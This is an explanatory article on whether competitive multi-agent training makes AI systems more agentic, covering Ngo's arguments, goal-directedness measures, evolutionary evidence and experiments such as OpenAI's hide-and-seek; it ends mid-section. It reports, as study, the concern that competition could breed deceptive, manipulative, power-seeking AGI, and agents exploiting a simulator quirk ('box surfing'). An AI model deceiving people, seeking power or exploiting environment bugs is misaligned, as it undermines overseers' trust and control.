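# Competitive multi-agent training: its effects on AI agency, and how well interaction effects can be predicted

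## What are competitive multi-agent training and agency?

Competitive multi-agent training is a machine learning method in which an AI system gets better at a task by competing against other AI systems that gain when it loses. The opponents are often copies of the system itself. Researchers have used the method to train programs that have beaten human experts at Go, chess, poker and StarCraft. In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, suggested in *AGI safety from first principles* that it might also make an AI more of an agent, because competition rewards longer plans and quicker adaptation. He added that the overall effect of many interacting agents seems very difficult to predict. Both claims rest on ideas from reinforcement learning and game theory, and on the word "agency", which researchers use in several senses.

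### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in an environment in pursuit of a reward or goal, observes its situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it observes into an action. One run from start to finish, such as a single game of chess, is an episode. Over many episodes a learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the aim as a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Most algorithms also shrink rewards that come later. They multiply a reward by a discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay, so that the quantity to maximise becomes

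r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The designer chooses the discount factor γ before training starts. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value, and a reward a hundred steps away counts for almost nothing. With γ = 0.99, the reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 37%.

Learning gets harder when the environment contains other learners. Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors against a co-player (any other agent in the same environment, rival or partner) that favours rock. The agent learns to play paper. The co-player, which is also learning, shifts towards scissors, and now paper loses. The rules haven't changed, but the same action brings a different reward, so the agent's past experience is no longer reliable. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists this problem, called non-stationarity, among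 the main difficulties of the field. Many guarantees that a single learner will settle on a good policy assume that the environment stays fixed, which isn't true when several agents are learning.

### Choosing the opponents

A designer can avoid the problem by using opponents that never learn. A scripted bot or a frozen network follows the same policy in every episode, so for the learner it is part of the environment, and the task is ordinary reinforcement learning again. However, the learner may find a single weakness, exploit it every time, and have nothing further to learn.

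In self-play, the co-players are current or past copies of the agent. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of search methods that came out of game-playing programs, points out that the agent therefore always meets an opponent of comparable skill, which improves as the agent does. The review also found that authors use "self-play" loosely, sometimes for systems with no opponent at all. Within the strict sense, *Competing for pixels* (2024) distinguishes "vanilla" self-play, which always uses the newest copy, from "fictitious" self-play, which draws opponents at random from the agent's past versions. Drawing from past versions makes the agent less likely to forget how to beat an old strategy.

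In population training, several policies learn at the same time, and a rule decides which ones train against each other. The boundary with self-play is blurry, and Zhang and colleagues describe the whole family of methods using a pool of policies and a table of probabilities for which policy trains against which. The choice of opponents matters for any claim about how competition affects an AI, because "it trained against opponents" can describe a network that beat one fixed bot a million times or one that played hundreds of different opponents.

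### What the players want

Games also differ in how far the players' interests agree. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain equals the other's loss. In a fully cooperative game, all players receive the same reward, like cooks who share a score for the meals they serve. Most real-life situations are mixed-motive. For example, two drivers merging into one lane each want to go first, but neither wants a crash. Adding players to a zero-sum game can also create mixed motives, since two of three players may gain together while the third loses.

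The standard example of a mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and score as follows (the row player's points come first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player earns 5 by defecting instead of 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player earns 1 by defecting instead of 0. Defection is therefore the row player's best response to either choice, and because the game is symmetric, the same is true for the column player. Both defect and get 1, although they would each get 3 if both cooperated.

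Mutual defection here is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is not one, because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. A game like this, where each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate, is a social dilemma. An equilibrium can also involve random choice. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, giving each option a one-third chance. The definition does not establish whether learning agents will ever reach an equilibrium.

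### Six traits of agency

A program that wins games is not thereby much of an agent in Ngo's sense. He separates what a system's designers selected it to do well from what the system itself aims at, and he thought it probable that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, the programs that learned StarCraft II and Dota 2, were good at winning without any grasp of what winning was. What he means by agency is a set of further abilities:

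| Trait | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | A physics model that predicts a whole room but leaves out its own computer lacks this |
| Planning | Considers many possible courses of action, long ones included | A chess player compares several lines before touching a piece |
| Consequentialism | Picks among plans by the value of their outcomes | A GPS navigator, to a small extent, when it steers drivers around a jam |
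| Scale | Responds to effects far off in space and time | A chief executive weighs what a factory will earn in ten years |
| Coherence | Works as a whole towards the one plan it judges best | A dieter standing in front of a cake lacks this |
| Flexibility | Changes its plans when circumstances change | A driver finds the bridge closed and takes another |

Ngo treats each trait as a matter of degree and does not claim that the list is complete. A system may score high on one trait and low on another. A calculator probably has none of the six, most animals have some self-awareness, consequentialism and coherence, and a very capable question-answering system could lack planning or consequentialism. His remark about competition mainly concerns planning, scale and flexibility. Adding consequentialism to these three gives a workable definition of agency: the degree to which a system plans, judges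 plans by their outcomes, looks far ahead and adapts its plans.

### Which traits can researchers measure?

Planning is the trait with the most direct evidence, because researchers can look inside the network. They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a particular piece of information in the network's internal activity. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, trained one on Leela Chess Zero, a chess network that learned by self-play. In positions where the network found a single best line, the probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Because a probe can pick up information that the network never uses, they also altered the activity on squares where future moves would land, and this had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move. However, *The Algorithm Is Not the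 Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors can override even a working lookahead mechanism in determining what the network plays.

The same approach works on language models, with weaker results so far. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on small grid mazes, which the model moved through one step at a time. A decoder recovered the next step from the model's activity just before it acted 66.5% of the time. It recovered the next five steps in the right order 7.3% of the time at best, which is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing but only weak evidence of a plan. Altering single layers of the network did not change the model's actions, so the study does not show the causal link that Jenner and colleagues found for chess.

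Their experiment also shows why behaviour alone is not enough to judge how strongly a model pursues a goal. A probe recovered a blurred map of the maze from the model's activity, and on average 58% of the model's wrong moves were right on that map. The bad map explains these errors better than weak pursuit of the goal, which an observer who counted only errors would have inferred. In a different kind of lapse, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs in mazes with a key but no door. This looks more like a habit from other games than a choice based on the outcome.

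To separate will from skill, so to speak, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the share of its own ability that a system actually uses:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

Suppose a model must stack the two tallest blocks from a set. Random picks give a tower of 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and it builds one of 16.5 cm. The model gained 1.5 cm over random picks out of a possible 2 cm, so its goal-directedness (GD) is 0.75. To estimate what a model's skills would allow, the researchers tested each subskill separately and simulated what a model that used all of them would achieve. Most of the models they tested, in March and April 2025, scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring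 was only one step in a larger task. Those models and their scores are now out of date, but the method can still be used on newer models. One of the tasks also roughly tests flexibility, because the environment replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and the model had to recover.

The tools for measuring the remaining traits are cruder. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, describes a rating protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades coherence by whether a system's reasoning is consistent, and purpose by levels that start at purely reactive behaviour. Researchers could in principle test scale by moving a reward further away and checking whether the system's choice changes. None of these methods measures self-awareness.

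### A formal alternative

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it is fair to ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Its running example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The method takes a candidate goal, here getting the cheese, and builds a family of model mice that pursue it with every degree of competence and are otherwise as random as possible. In each model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), so a mouse with β = 0 moves at random and one with a very large β never errs. The method then finds the β that best predicts the real mouse and measures how much better that model predicts than a coin flip.

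For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best model assigns its moves an average log-probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting by coin flip gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's "maximum entropy goal-directedness". A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and a mouse that moves randomly scores 0. A mouse that always runs from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure reflects how tightly behaviour depends on the goal, not whether the mouse moves towards or away from it.

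In a small grid world, the score fell as MacDermott and colleagues mixed more random moves into the policy, as it should. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of goal-directedness. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so raw scores from a long game and a short one are not comparable. The method requires being able to run different policies in the environment, and it may take too much computation for large systems. The score also depends heavily on which variables the researcher includes.

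Competition makes the measure harder to apply. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, add a second mouse to the maze. If both mice race for one piece of cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. This mutual dependence creates a loop in the causal diagram, which the measure requires to run one way. Game theory can remove the loop by solving for equilibria, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that a score shows only how well some formal model fits a system.

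The conclusion seems too strong if the aim is only to compare agents. A researcher can freeze one opponent's policy, which turns the game back into a single-agent problem, and then give the same test to an agent trained against rivals and one trained alone. This would show whether competition raised the agent's score, though only relative to that opponent and that choice of goal. Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to use the raw weights of up to 1,000 small networks to tell which of two tasks each had learned. They did no better than chance, but raw weights are much harder to interpret than the activity of one network as it acts.

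### Three things called "horizon"

Much of the argument about competition concerns how far ahead an AI looks, and here one word covers three quantities.

The training horizon is how far ahead rewards count during training. The designer sets it through the discount factor γ or the episode length. The weights on successive rewards, 1, γ, γ², …, add up to 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of roughly a hundred steps. Lookahead is the number of future moves that a policy represents when it chooses its current move, and researchers have to look for it with probes. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that Leela's network contained information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though the depth varied greatly between positions. A third quantity is the length of task that a system can complete, usually measured by the time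 a skilled person would need.

Evidence about an agent's training horizon, the length of the tasks it completes, or its lookahead is not evidence about the other two. A robot trained over episodes of ten thousand steps might learn to keep its right hand on the wall, which would get it out of any maze whose walls all connect, however large. Its training horizon and its tasks would both be long, but its lookahead would be zero, because it would have learned a reflex that already accounts for the long-run value of each action. Conversely, a network that represents seven moves of chess cannot run a ten-minute errand. A higher discount factor makes distant rewards worth planning for, but experiments have to determine whether a given network responds with plans or with better reflexes.

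### Interaction effects

Ngo's second claim is about predicting interaction effects, which are outcomes of several agents learning or acting together that tests of each agent alone do not reveal. Even simple pricing software can produce one. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology (*Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011, archived by the AI Incident Database). Once a day, the first seller's software set its price to 0.9983 times the second seller's, which made it slightly cheaper. Some hours later, the second seller's software set its price to 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen guessed that the second seller did not own the book and needed a margin to buy it elsewhere if an order came in.

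Either rule is harmless against a rival whose price stays fixed, because the first settles 0.17% below that price and the second 27% above it. Together they multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268 every day, so it doubles in about three days, and a copy that starts at $135 passes $23 million in just over seven weeks. The more expensive copy peaked at $23,698,655.93. The next day the first seller's price dropped to $106.23, probably because an Amazon employee had noticed, Eisen told UPI (2011). The second seller's software then lowered its price to $134.97.

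Anyone who had both multipliers could have forecast the spiral with simple arithmetic, because the two pricing rules were fixed and had one number each. Eisen worked out the multipliers from the listings and could predict the next price to several digits. But agents that learn keep changing their rules in response to one another, and a neural network's policy isn't a single number that an observer can get from a web page.

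## Why might competition make an AI more agentic?

Ngo's remark about competition takes up only a few sentences of *AGI safety from first principles*, but it depends on a longer argument about where agency comes from. It is tempting to assume that any sufficiently intelligent system will have goals and make plans to reach them. Ngo thinks instead that agency is a set of abilities which a system has to develop during training, and that it won't develop them unless the training selects for them. His subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks. The argument goes roughly like this:

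1. An AI becomes agentic only if its training selects for agency.
2. Training in a complex environment, such as a simulated 3D world, does select for agency, because agents that strategise about the long-term effects of their actions generally do better there.
3. Rivals strengthen the selection. An agent that faces adversaries needs to adapt its plans when they interfere, and it gains from considering more plans, over a longer timescale, than any of them does.
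4. So an AGI trained in a complex environment with rivals would probably be more agentic than one trained in a complex environment without them.

Ngo immediately adds a caveat about prediction, using the example of human altruism, which developed through interactions between many people and is sometimes non-consequentialist. Someone who returns a lost wallet because keeping it would be wrong, for instance, is not choosing by outcomes. Judging plans by their outcomes is part of agency, so interacting with many agents might weaken that part while strengthening others. The caveat therefore casts doubt on the direction of the effect as well as its size.

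### Does agency need selection?

Ngo's main evidence that agency needs selection is Moravec's paradox, the observation that the skills humans find hardest are often the easiest for machines, and vice versa. People find scientific research hard but have goals and desires naturally, so if the paradox holds here, an AI might learn to do research before it has anything like a desire. He also points to the human visual system, which does very useful processing without being very goal-directed, and he can imagine language models that answer questions no human can and still have none of the traits of agency.

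There are reasons to doubt this, and Ngo gives some of them himself. Humans developed general intelligence because they had to act in an open-ended world, so it may be difficult to train an AI for intellectual work without also making it an agent. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he said that working out subgoals on the way to a distant goal seems core to general intelligence. If that is right, any training that makes an AI generally capable also teaches it a good deal of planning, and competition adds less. Developers could also make an AI highly agentic without competition by selecting for agency directly. They have commercial reasons to do so, since a system that can find its own way to a goal is more useful than one that needs instructions for every step.

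### When does a rival reward planning?

The claim that rivals select for planning depends on the rival and on the game. An agent needs no plan to beat an opponent that always plays rock. A much better opponent can make planning just as useless. Against one that picks rock, paper and scissors at random, every choice wins a third of the time, loses a third of the time and draws otherwise. With a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, the expected payoff is

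⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × (−1) + ⅓ × 0 = 0

whatever the agent does, and no amount of foresight can raise it. Planning pays only when early moves change which later moves are available or worthwhile, and when the opponent leaves something for a planner to exploit or prevent.

Ngo's standard is also relative, because he says that agents benefit from looking further ahead than their competitors. If every rival looks two moves ahead, an agent that looks three moves ahead may win. Its rivals then come under pressure to match it, and once they do, an agent has to look four moves ahead to gain an advantage. This could go on for a long time, but only while the benefit of looking another move ahead outweighs the extra computing time or network capacity it needs. In tic-tac-toe it would stop almost at once, since two players who have memorised the right replies always draw.

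The training horizon also limits the effect of competition, because even the strongest rival creates no direct pressure to plan beyond it. Ngo accepts that AIs will always train on a smaller scale than the world they end up acting in, and that any large-scale goals would have to come from generalisation. He suggests that agents competing in a small domain might acquire the goal of outcompeting each other and keep it when they later operate on a very large scale. This is a conjecture about the agents' goals, and it could be true even if they plan no better than agents trained alone.

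### Winning without goals

Competitive training rewards winning, and planning is only one way to win. Ngo doubts whether AlphaStar understood what winning was, and uses Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" to describe this kind of ability. His other example is insects, which contribute to complex societies because evolution gave them the right instincts. An agent could likewise learn to beat its rivals by acquiring a very large set of good reactions. Self-play sometimes produces lookahead, as it did in the chess network Leela, but an AI's record of wins would look much the same whether or not it planned ahead.

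Humans are also a less clear example of agency than they seem. Evolution gave people short-term drives, including a drive towards power itself, and Ngo finds it hard to tell how much of their pursuit of money and influence comes from these drives and how much from reasoning that money and influence are useful. Our species took over the world without anyone strategising over centuries, because many individuals each invented a slightly better tool or explored slightly further. Someone who saw only the result might wrongly infer that the species had planned it.

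### Rich worlds without rivals

Ngo argues that complex environments select for agency. This makes it hard to test the effect of competition by itself, because adding rivals also makes an environment more complex. If agents trained with rivals plan further ahead, the cause may be the complexity rather than the competition.

An environment can reward planning and flexibility without containing any rivals. An agent alone in a simulated wilderness with long winters, for example, has to store food months before it needs it, choose a shelter before the weather turns, and change its route when a river floods. A fair experiment on the effect of competition would therefore compare agents that face learning rivals with agents that face equally difficult hazards of some other kind, and give both groups the same test afterwards.

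Rivals that learn make the task harder as they improve, which researchers call an autocurriculum. By contrast, an agent training alone in a wilderness has nothing more to learn once it can survive every flood and winter, unless the designer makes them worse. Autocurricula are therefore a good reason to expect competition to produce more skill. They support a prediction about agency only if the extra skill consists of planning, which depends on the game.

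### Eight claims about multi-agent training

Ngo's follow-up, *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, separates several arguments that people tend to conflate. Four of the claims are about multi-agent training: that it is one of the most likely ways to build AGI, that it is one of the most dangerous, that standard safety techniques won't work in it, and that it makes important new safety techniques possible.

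He lists it as likely because interaction with others was a key feature of the evolution of human intelligence. Competition between humans supplied challenges that were always of roughly the right difficulty. Cooperation led to language, and sharing ideas let humans accumulate skills and knowledge. So his case for multi-agent training relies on cooperation at least as much as on competition.

The argument that competition is dangerous also starts from humans, who deceive, manipulate and seek power. Ngo finds it plausible that competition with other people drove the development of many of these traits. On this view, an AGI trained to answer questions or do other tasks of limited scope would be safer and less goal-directed. Several groups have run experiments to test whether competition has this effect on language models.

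Standard safety techniques might fail in a world of many agents, because most of them rely on a well-designed reward, and the reward there may have little to do with what the agents learn. Ngo compares GPT-3, a language model trained directly to produce text, with early humans, whom evolution selected only for reproductive fitness. Humans acquired language anyway, because it helped them deal with each other. The tasks in such a training world may also not correspond to anything people want an AI to do, which makes it unclear what good behaviour there would look like. Further training on real tasks might not be enough to override motives the agents had already acquired.

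One hope is that groups of agents can learn norms, or that designers can select them for obedience. Ngo seems to put limited weight on this. He told Filan that having many agents makes the safety problem harder, and that researchers should solve it for a single agent first rather than rely on "messy multi-agent dynamics" to make things go well.

The other four claims are about the world after training: that the first AGIs will arrive among many systems nearly as good, that people will deploy them as collectives, that poor coordination between them is a major source of existential risk, and that conflict between them could cause large-scale suffering. Ngo says he does not believe all eight claims are true as stated. He singles out the claim about coordination because he had seen little compelling explanation of why many AIs, each aligned with its own user, would together have catastrophic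 effects.

### Honesty, altruism and kinship

A reader objected in the comments that honesty also arose in groups, so if competition among humans produced deception, the same evolutionary history produced honesty too. The reader therefore thought it unclear whether an AI that learns alone, from the approval of human judges, would be more deceptive or less, but leaned towards optimism. A second commenter answered that honesty evolved because groups benefited from making lying harmful to the liar, and that an AI that learns alone among unchanging humans faces no such pressure. The first reader replied, fairly I think, that this supported the original point, because it means that honesty came from the group.

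The second commenter then argued that human evolution had a feature which AI training lacks, and quoted the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Imagine a rare gene that makes its carrier jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one in ten risk of death. Over ten rescues the gene loses one adult carrier on average. The number of copies it saves depends on how likely the child is to carry it:

| Child rescued | Chance that the child carries the gene | Copies saved per copy lost |
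|---|---|---|
| Own child, brother or sister | 1/2 | 5 |
| Grandchild, nephew or niece | 1/4 | 2.5 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 1.25 |
| First cousin once removed | 1/16 | 0.625 |

The gene spreads when the last number is above 1, so selection can favour risking one's life for a cousin but not for a more distant relative.

In self-play, an agent plays with copies of itself, but their shared weights don't favor altruism the way shared genes do in Haldane's example. A standard learning algorithm reinforces each player's actions according to that player's own reward. If one copy gives up points to help another, the algorithm makes the helpful action less likely, even though both copies run on the same network. To favor altruism, the designer would have to make the copies share their rewards, or select whole groups by their joint results. Human altruism is good evidence that interaction can have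 surprising effects, but a particular training method may leave out the mechanism behind that altruism.

### Can social life select for intelligence?

Unrelated individuals can also cooperate through reciprocity, in which each helps those who have helped it before. This requires some memory and judgement. The social intelligence hypothesis holds that the demands of dealing with others drove the evolution of advanced intelligence, and one version of it emphasizes reciprocity. The hypothesis has to explain why humans evolved a brain that makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its oxygen.

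In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) tested the idea with simulated individuals, each a small neural network. Each network took both players' payoffs from the previous round as input and produced a probability of cooperating in the next. It could have up to ten nodes for computation and ten for memory between its input and output. The number of these nodes served as the measure of intelligence, and a network's fitness was its average payoff per round minus a penalty for that number. A network with none of these nodes repeated its first move in every round.

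The networks played repeated rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or the snowdrift game. In the snowdrift game, the worst outcome is mutual defection, as when two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and neither will shovel. The payoffs were:

| Outcome for the player | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Defects against a cooperator | 7 | 8 |
| Both cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 |
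| Cooperates with a defector | 1 | 2 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is no cooperation at all. In the snowdrift game it is a mixture. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 5x + 2(1 − x) and a defector earns 8x + 1(1 − x), and the two are equal when x is one quarter. (The figure in the simulations was 23%.)

Each population had 50 networks, and every network played every other. Fitter networks left more offspring, whose connections and number of nodes mutated at random. McNally and colleagues ran this for 50,000 generations, ten times for each game, for a total of 50 million networks. Many evolved strategies resembled tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, but they often had a longer memory. Some, for example, waited for two defections before retaliating.

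Selection for more nodes was strongest when cooperation was rising above its single-round equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma shows why. In a population that always defects, extra nodes are only a disadvantage. Once some players return cooperation, a network that can recognise them scores 6 a round instead of 2, which outweighs the disadvantage of the extra nodes. When cooperation becomes common, networks that cooperate with everyone can spread too. Defectors then invade, and the cycle begins again. In the snowdrift game, the process could also reinforce itself, because selection for intelligence increased as intelligent strategies became more common.

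This partly supports Ngo's argument, because it shows that co-players can select for more complex cognition, at least in a model. But the selection pressure came from a mixture of cooperation and conflict, and it disappeared when everyone was purely hostile. The networks also became better at remembering and responding, which is closer to flexibility than to planning. Tit-for-tat, for example, responds to the previous round without considering future ones. McNally and colleagues say that the number of nodes measures a network's potential for complex behaviour, not how wise its behaviour is.

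The results also give some support to Ngo's caveat, because the effect of intelligence on cooperation depended on the payoffs, even among networks with at most twenty inner nodes. In the prisoner's dilemma, more intelligent populations cooperated less on average, with a rank correlation of −0.23. In the snowdrift game, they cooperated very slightly more, with a correlation of 0.009. Greater intelligence widened the swings between high and low cooperation in both games.

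### What does the evidence from brains show?

Simulations can show that a mechanism works, but not that it made humans intelligent. Biologists have mostly looked for evidence of what did by comparing species, and their results conflict. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (2015) judged the support for ecological causes of human brain growth relatively weak, and reported that climate and parasites mattered much less than population density. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found that primate brain size was consistently associated with ecological factors, particularly diet, though they also found some evidence for sociality. In carnivores, the best predictor of brain size was home range size.

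More detailed measurements don't settle the matter. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) compared primates on the size of the whole brain and of two regions involved in planning and self-control. The distance a species travels each day, a rough measure of how hard it is to find food, predicted all three. Population density, a rough measure of social complexity, predicted the size of one region about as well as distance did, predicted whole-brain size much less well, and was not a significant predictor for the other region. The evidence for the social account is weaker still among birds. Hardie and Cooney (2022) studied 1,886 species in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* and found that the effects of social bonds and territoriality on brain size were not in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

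Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of measures. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (2022) found 44 comparative studies of brain size, which used different samples of species and different behavioural, ecological and cognitive measures. But even a firm correlation between group size and brain size wouldn't show that groups caused brains to grow, as González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) point out in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* Brains may have grown for some other reason and then made larger groups possible. And neither group size nor population density distinguishes rivals from partners, so confirming the social hypothesis would still leave open whether competition was responsible.

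They propose simulating the evolution of the brain instead, with a model that separates the two. The simulated females divide their energy among the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body, so growing one leaves less for the others. A larger brain supports more skill, which the females use to get energy in four kinds of challenge: alone against the environment, with a partner against the environment, against another individual, and with a partner against another pair. González-Forero and Gardner used an earlier version in 2018 to weigh ecological against social causes of brain growth.

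A later version, described in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024), reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven species in the human lineage. The paper found that selection acted on fertility, in the form of mature ovarian follicles, and that brain size rose with it because the two had become genetically linked. Direct selection for brain size did not cause the expansion. The link arose if individuals lived in a challenging ecology and, it seems, had a culture that accumulated knowledge.

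This result follows partly from how the model is built. Survival is constant and fertility depends only on the follicles, so selection can act directly only on them, and a brain can help only by bringing in energy. The conditions that produce large brains are more informative, and González-Forero emphasises ecology and culture, not rivalry. The result also complicates Ngo's premise that agency won't arise without selection for it. If a trait that uses as much energy as the human brain could grow as a by-product, then some traits of agency might too, and a designer who avoided rewarding them could still get them.

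The comparison with AI has further limits. Brain size is not the same as agency, and humans are a single case in which competition, cooperation, hard environments and culture all acted together. Evolution could also enlarge the brain, but an AI's designer usually fixes the network's size before training, so an arms race between AIs would have to change what the networks compute.

These objections apply less to the more modest argument from evolution that Ngo made in his interview with Filan. He said that the environment in which humans evolved made them especially good at expanding into new areas, gathering resources and fighting, and much less specialised for mathematical research. He hopes that AIs will surpass people at useful and harmless work before they surpass them at seeking power. That hope requires only that the training environment affects which abilities come first. The stronger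 claim, that training against rivals in particular produces agents that plan further ahead, needs evidence from AIs that have trained against each other.

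## What skills do agents gain by competing in simulated worlds?

Between 2017 and 2019, several teams at OpenAI and DeepMind trained neural networks against each other in video games and simulated physical worlds. The agents learned skills they weren't directly rewarded for, such as feinting, building forts and guarding a base. It is harder to tell whether they also learned to plan, because a well-practised habit and a plan can look the same on video.

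### How an autocurriculum works

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) uses a solitaire version of Go to illustrate how competition can give players more to learn. One player puts black stones on a 19 × 19 board and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the white stones get in the way of the black walls, and the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

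Leibo and colleagues gave the name "autocurriculum" to the sequence of challenges that learners create for one another in this way. Between two rivals, A and B, it works like this:

1. A finds a strategy that beats the one B is using.
2. B's strategy now earns less than before, so B's learning algorithm moves away from it, towards something that beats A.
3. B's reply lowers what A's strategy earns, and A has to learn again.

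Each agent pursues its reward and gives up old habits because they no longer bring reward, so neither needs a bonus for trying new things. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

Self-play also keeps opponents close to the right difficulty. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) points out that a beginner who trained only against a grandmaster would never win a game and so would have no reward to learn from. An agent learns little from uneven matches partly because the learning algorithm compares the actions that led to wins with those that led to losses, and nearly every game ends the same way. If an agent wins with probability p, the variance of its results (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for evenly matched players but only about 0.01 for an agent that wins one game in a hundred.

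An autocurriculum does not necessarily make agents more skilled, though. In rock-paper-scissors, each reply creates a new problem for the other side, but after three changes the players are back where they started. The same can happen in a complicated game if agents forget how to beat strategies their rivals have stopped using.

### Early contests between simulated bodies

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, had pairs of simulated humanoids or four-legged "ants" compete in four contests. In sumo, an agent wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring. The other contests were a race to opposite goals, a game in which one agent blocks the other's way, and a penalty shoot-out. The winner usually got 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000.

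Competition could not start the process alone. An untrained humanoid can't stand up, so it almost never wins by moving at random. Bansal and colleagues therefore gave the agents an extra reward for basics such as standing and moving forward, and phased it out. The reward at each step was

α × (reward for basic movement) + (1 − α) × (result of the contest, paid at the last step)

and α shrank steadily to 0. The extra reward lasted for about 10–15% of a typical training run, and after that only the result counted.

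The agents went on to learn behaviours that were not part of either reward. Runners ducked under a blocker's raised arms, one sumo wrestler stepped aside at the edge of the ring as its opponent charged, and kickers moved quickly left and right in front of the goalkeeper. Agents that kept the movement reward throughout training lost to agents whose movement reward was removed along the way. In sumo, for example, those that kept it learned only to stand and move towards the centre. Competition therefore seems responsible for most of the skill.

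It is less clear that the competition produced planning. A kicker might feint because it predicts how the goalkeeper will respond, or because the algorithm reinforced sideways movement that happened to come before goals over thousands of earlier shots.

### Six stages of hide-and-seek

The best-known of these experiments has the same ambiguity. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek. Each team had one to three agents, and the arena had three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and walls and rooms that changed from game to game. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

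A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96 the seekers could not move, and nobody received a reward. At each later step, every hider got 1 point if the whole team was hidden, and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points if they strayed too far from the arena, but the reward did not directly depend on boxes or ramps.

| Stage | What the agents learned | Games played by then |
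|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Seekers chase, hiders run away | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls, lock them and hide inside | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders first take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | About 380 million |
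| Surf defence | Hiders lock every box they don't need before they build | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, so the final two surprised them. Surfing works because a quirk in the simulation lets an agent push itself along even when its feet are off the ground. If it stands on a box and holds on to it, the box moves too. The hiders responded by locking everything in place, but a team of one or two often didn't have time to finish.

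### What the six stages depended on

The simple reward led to six rounds of strategy, but the later ones depended on more than competition. They disappeared when Baker and colleagues changed details unrelated to the rivalry.

Training depended on the batch size, which is how much play the algorithm uses for each adjustment of the network. With the default of 64,000 stretches of ten steps each, the agents needed 132.3 million games, or 34 hours of training, to reach ramp defence. With half that batch size, they needed about as many games. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, training never converged.

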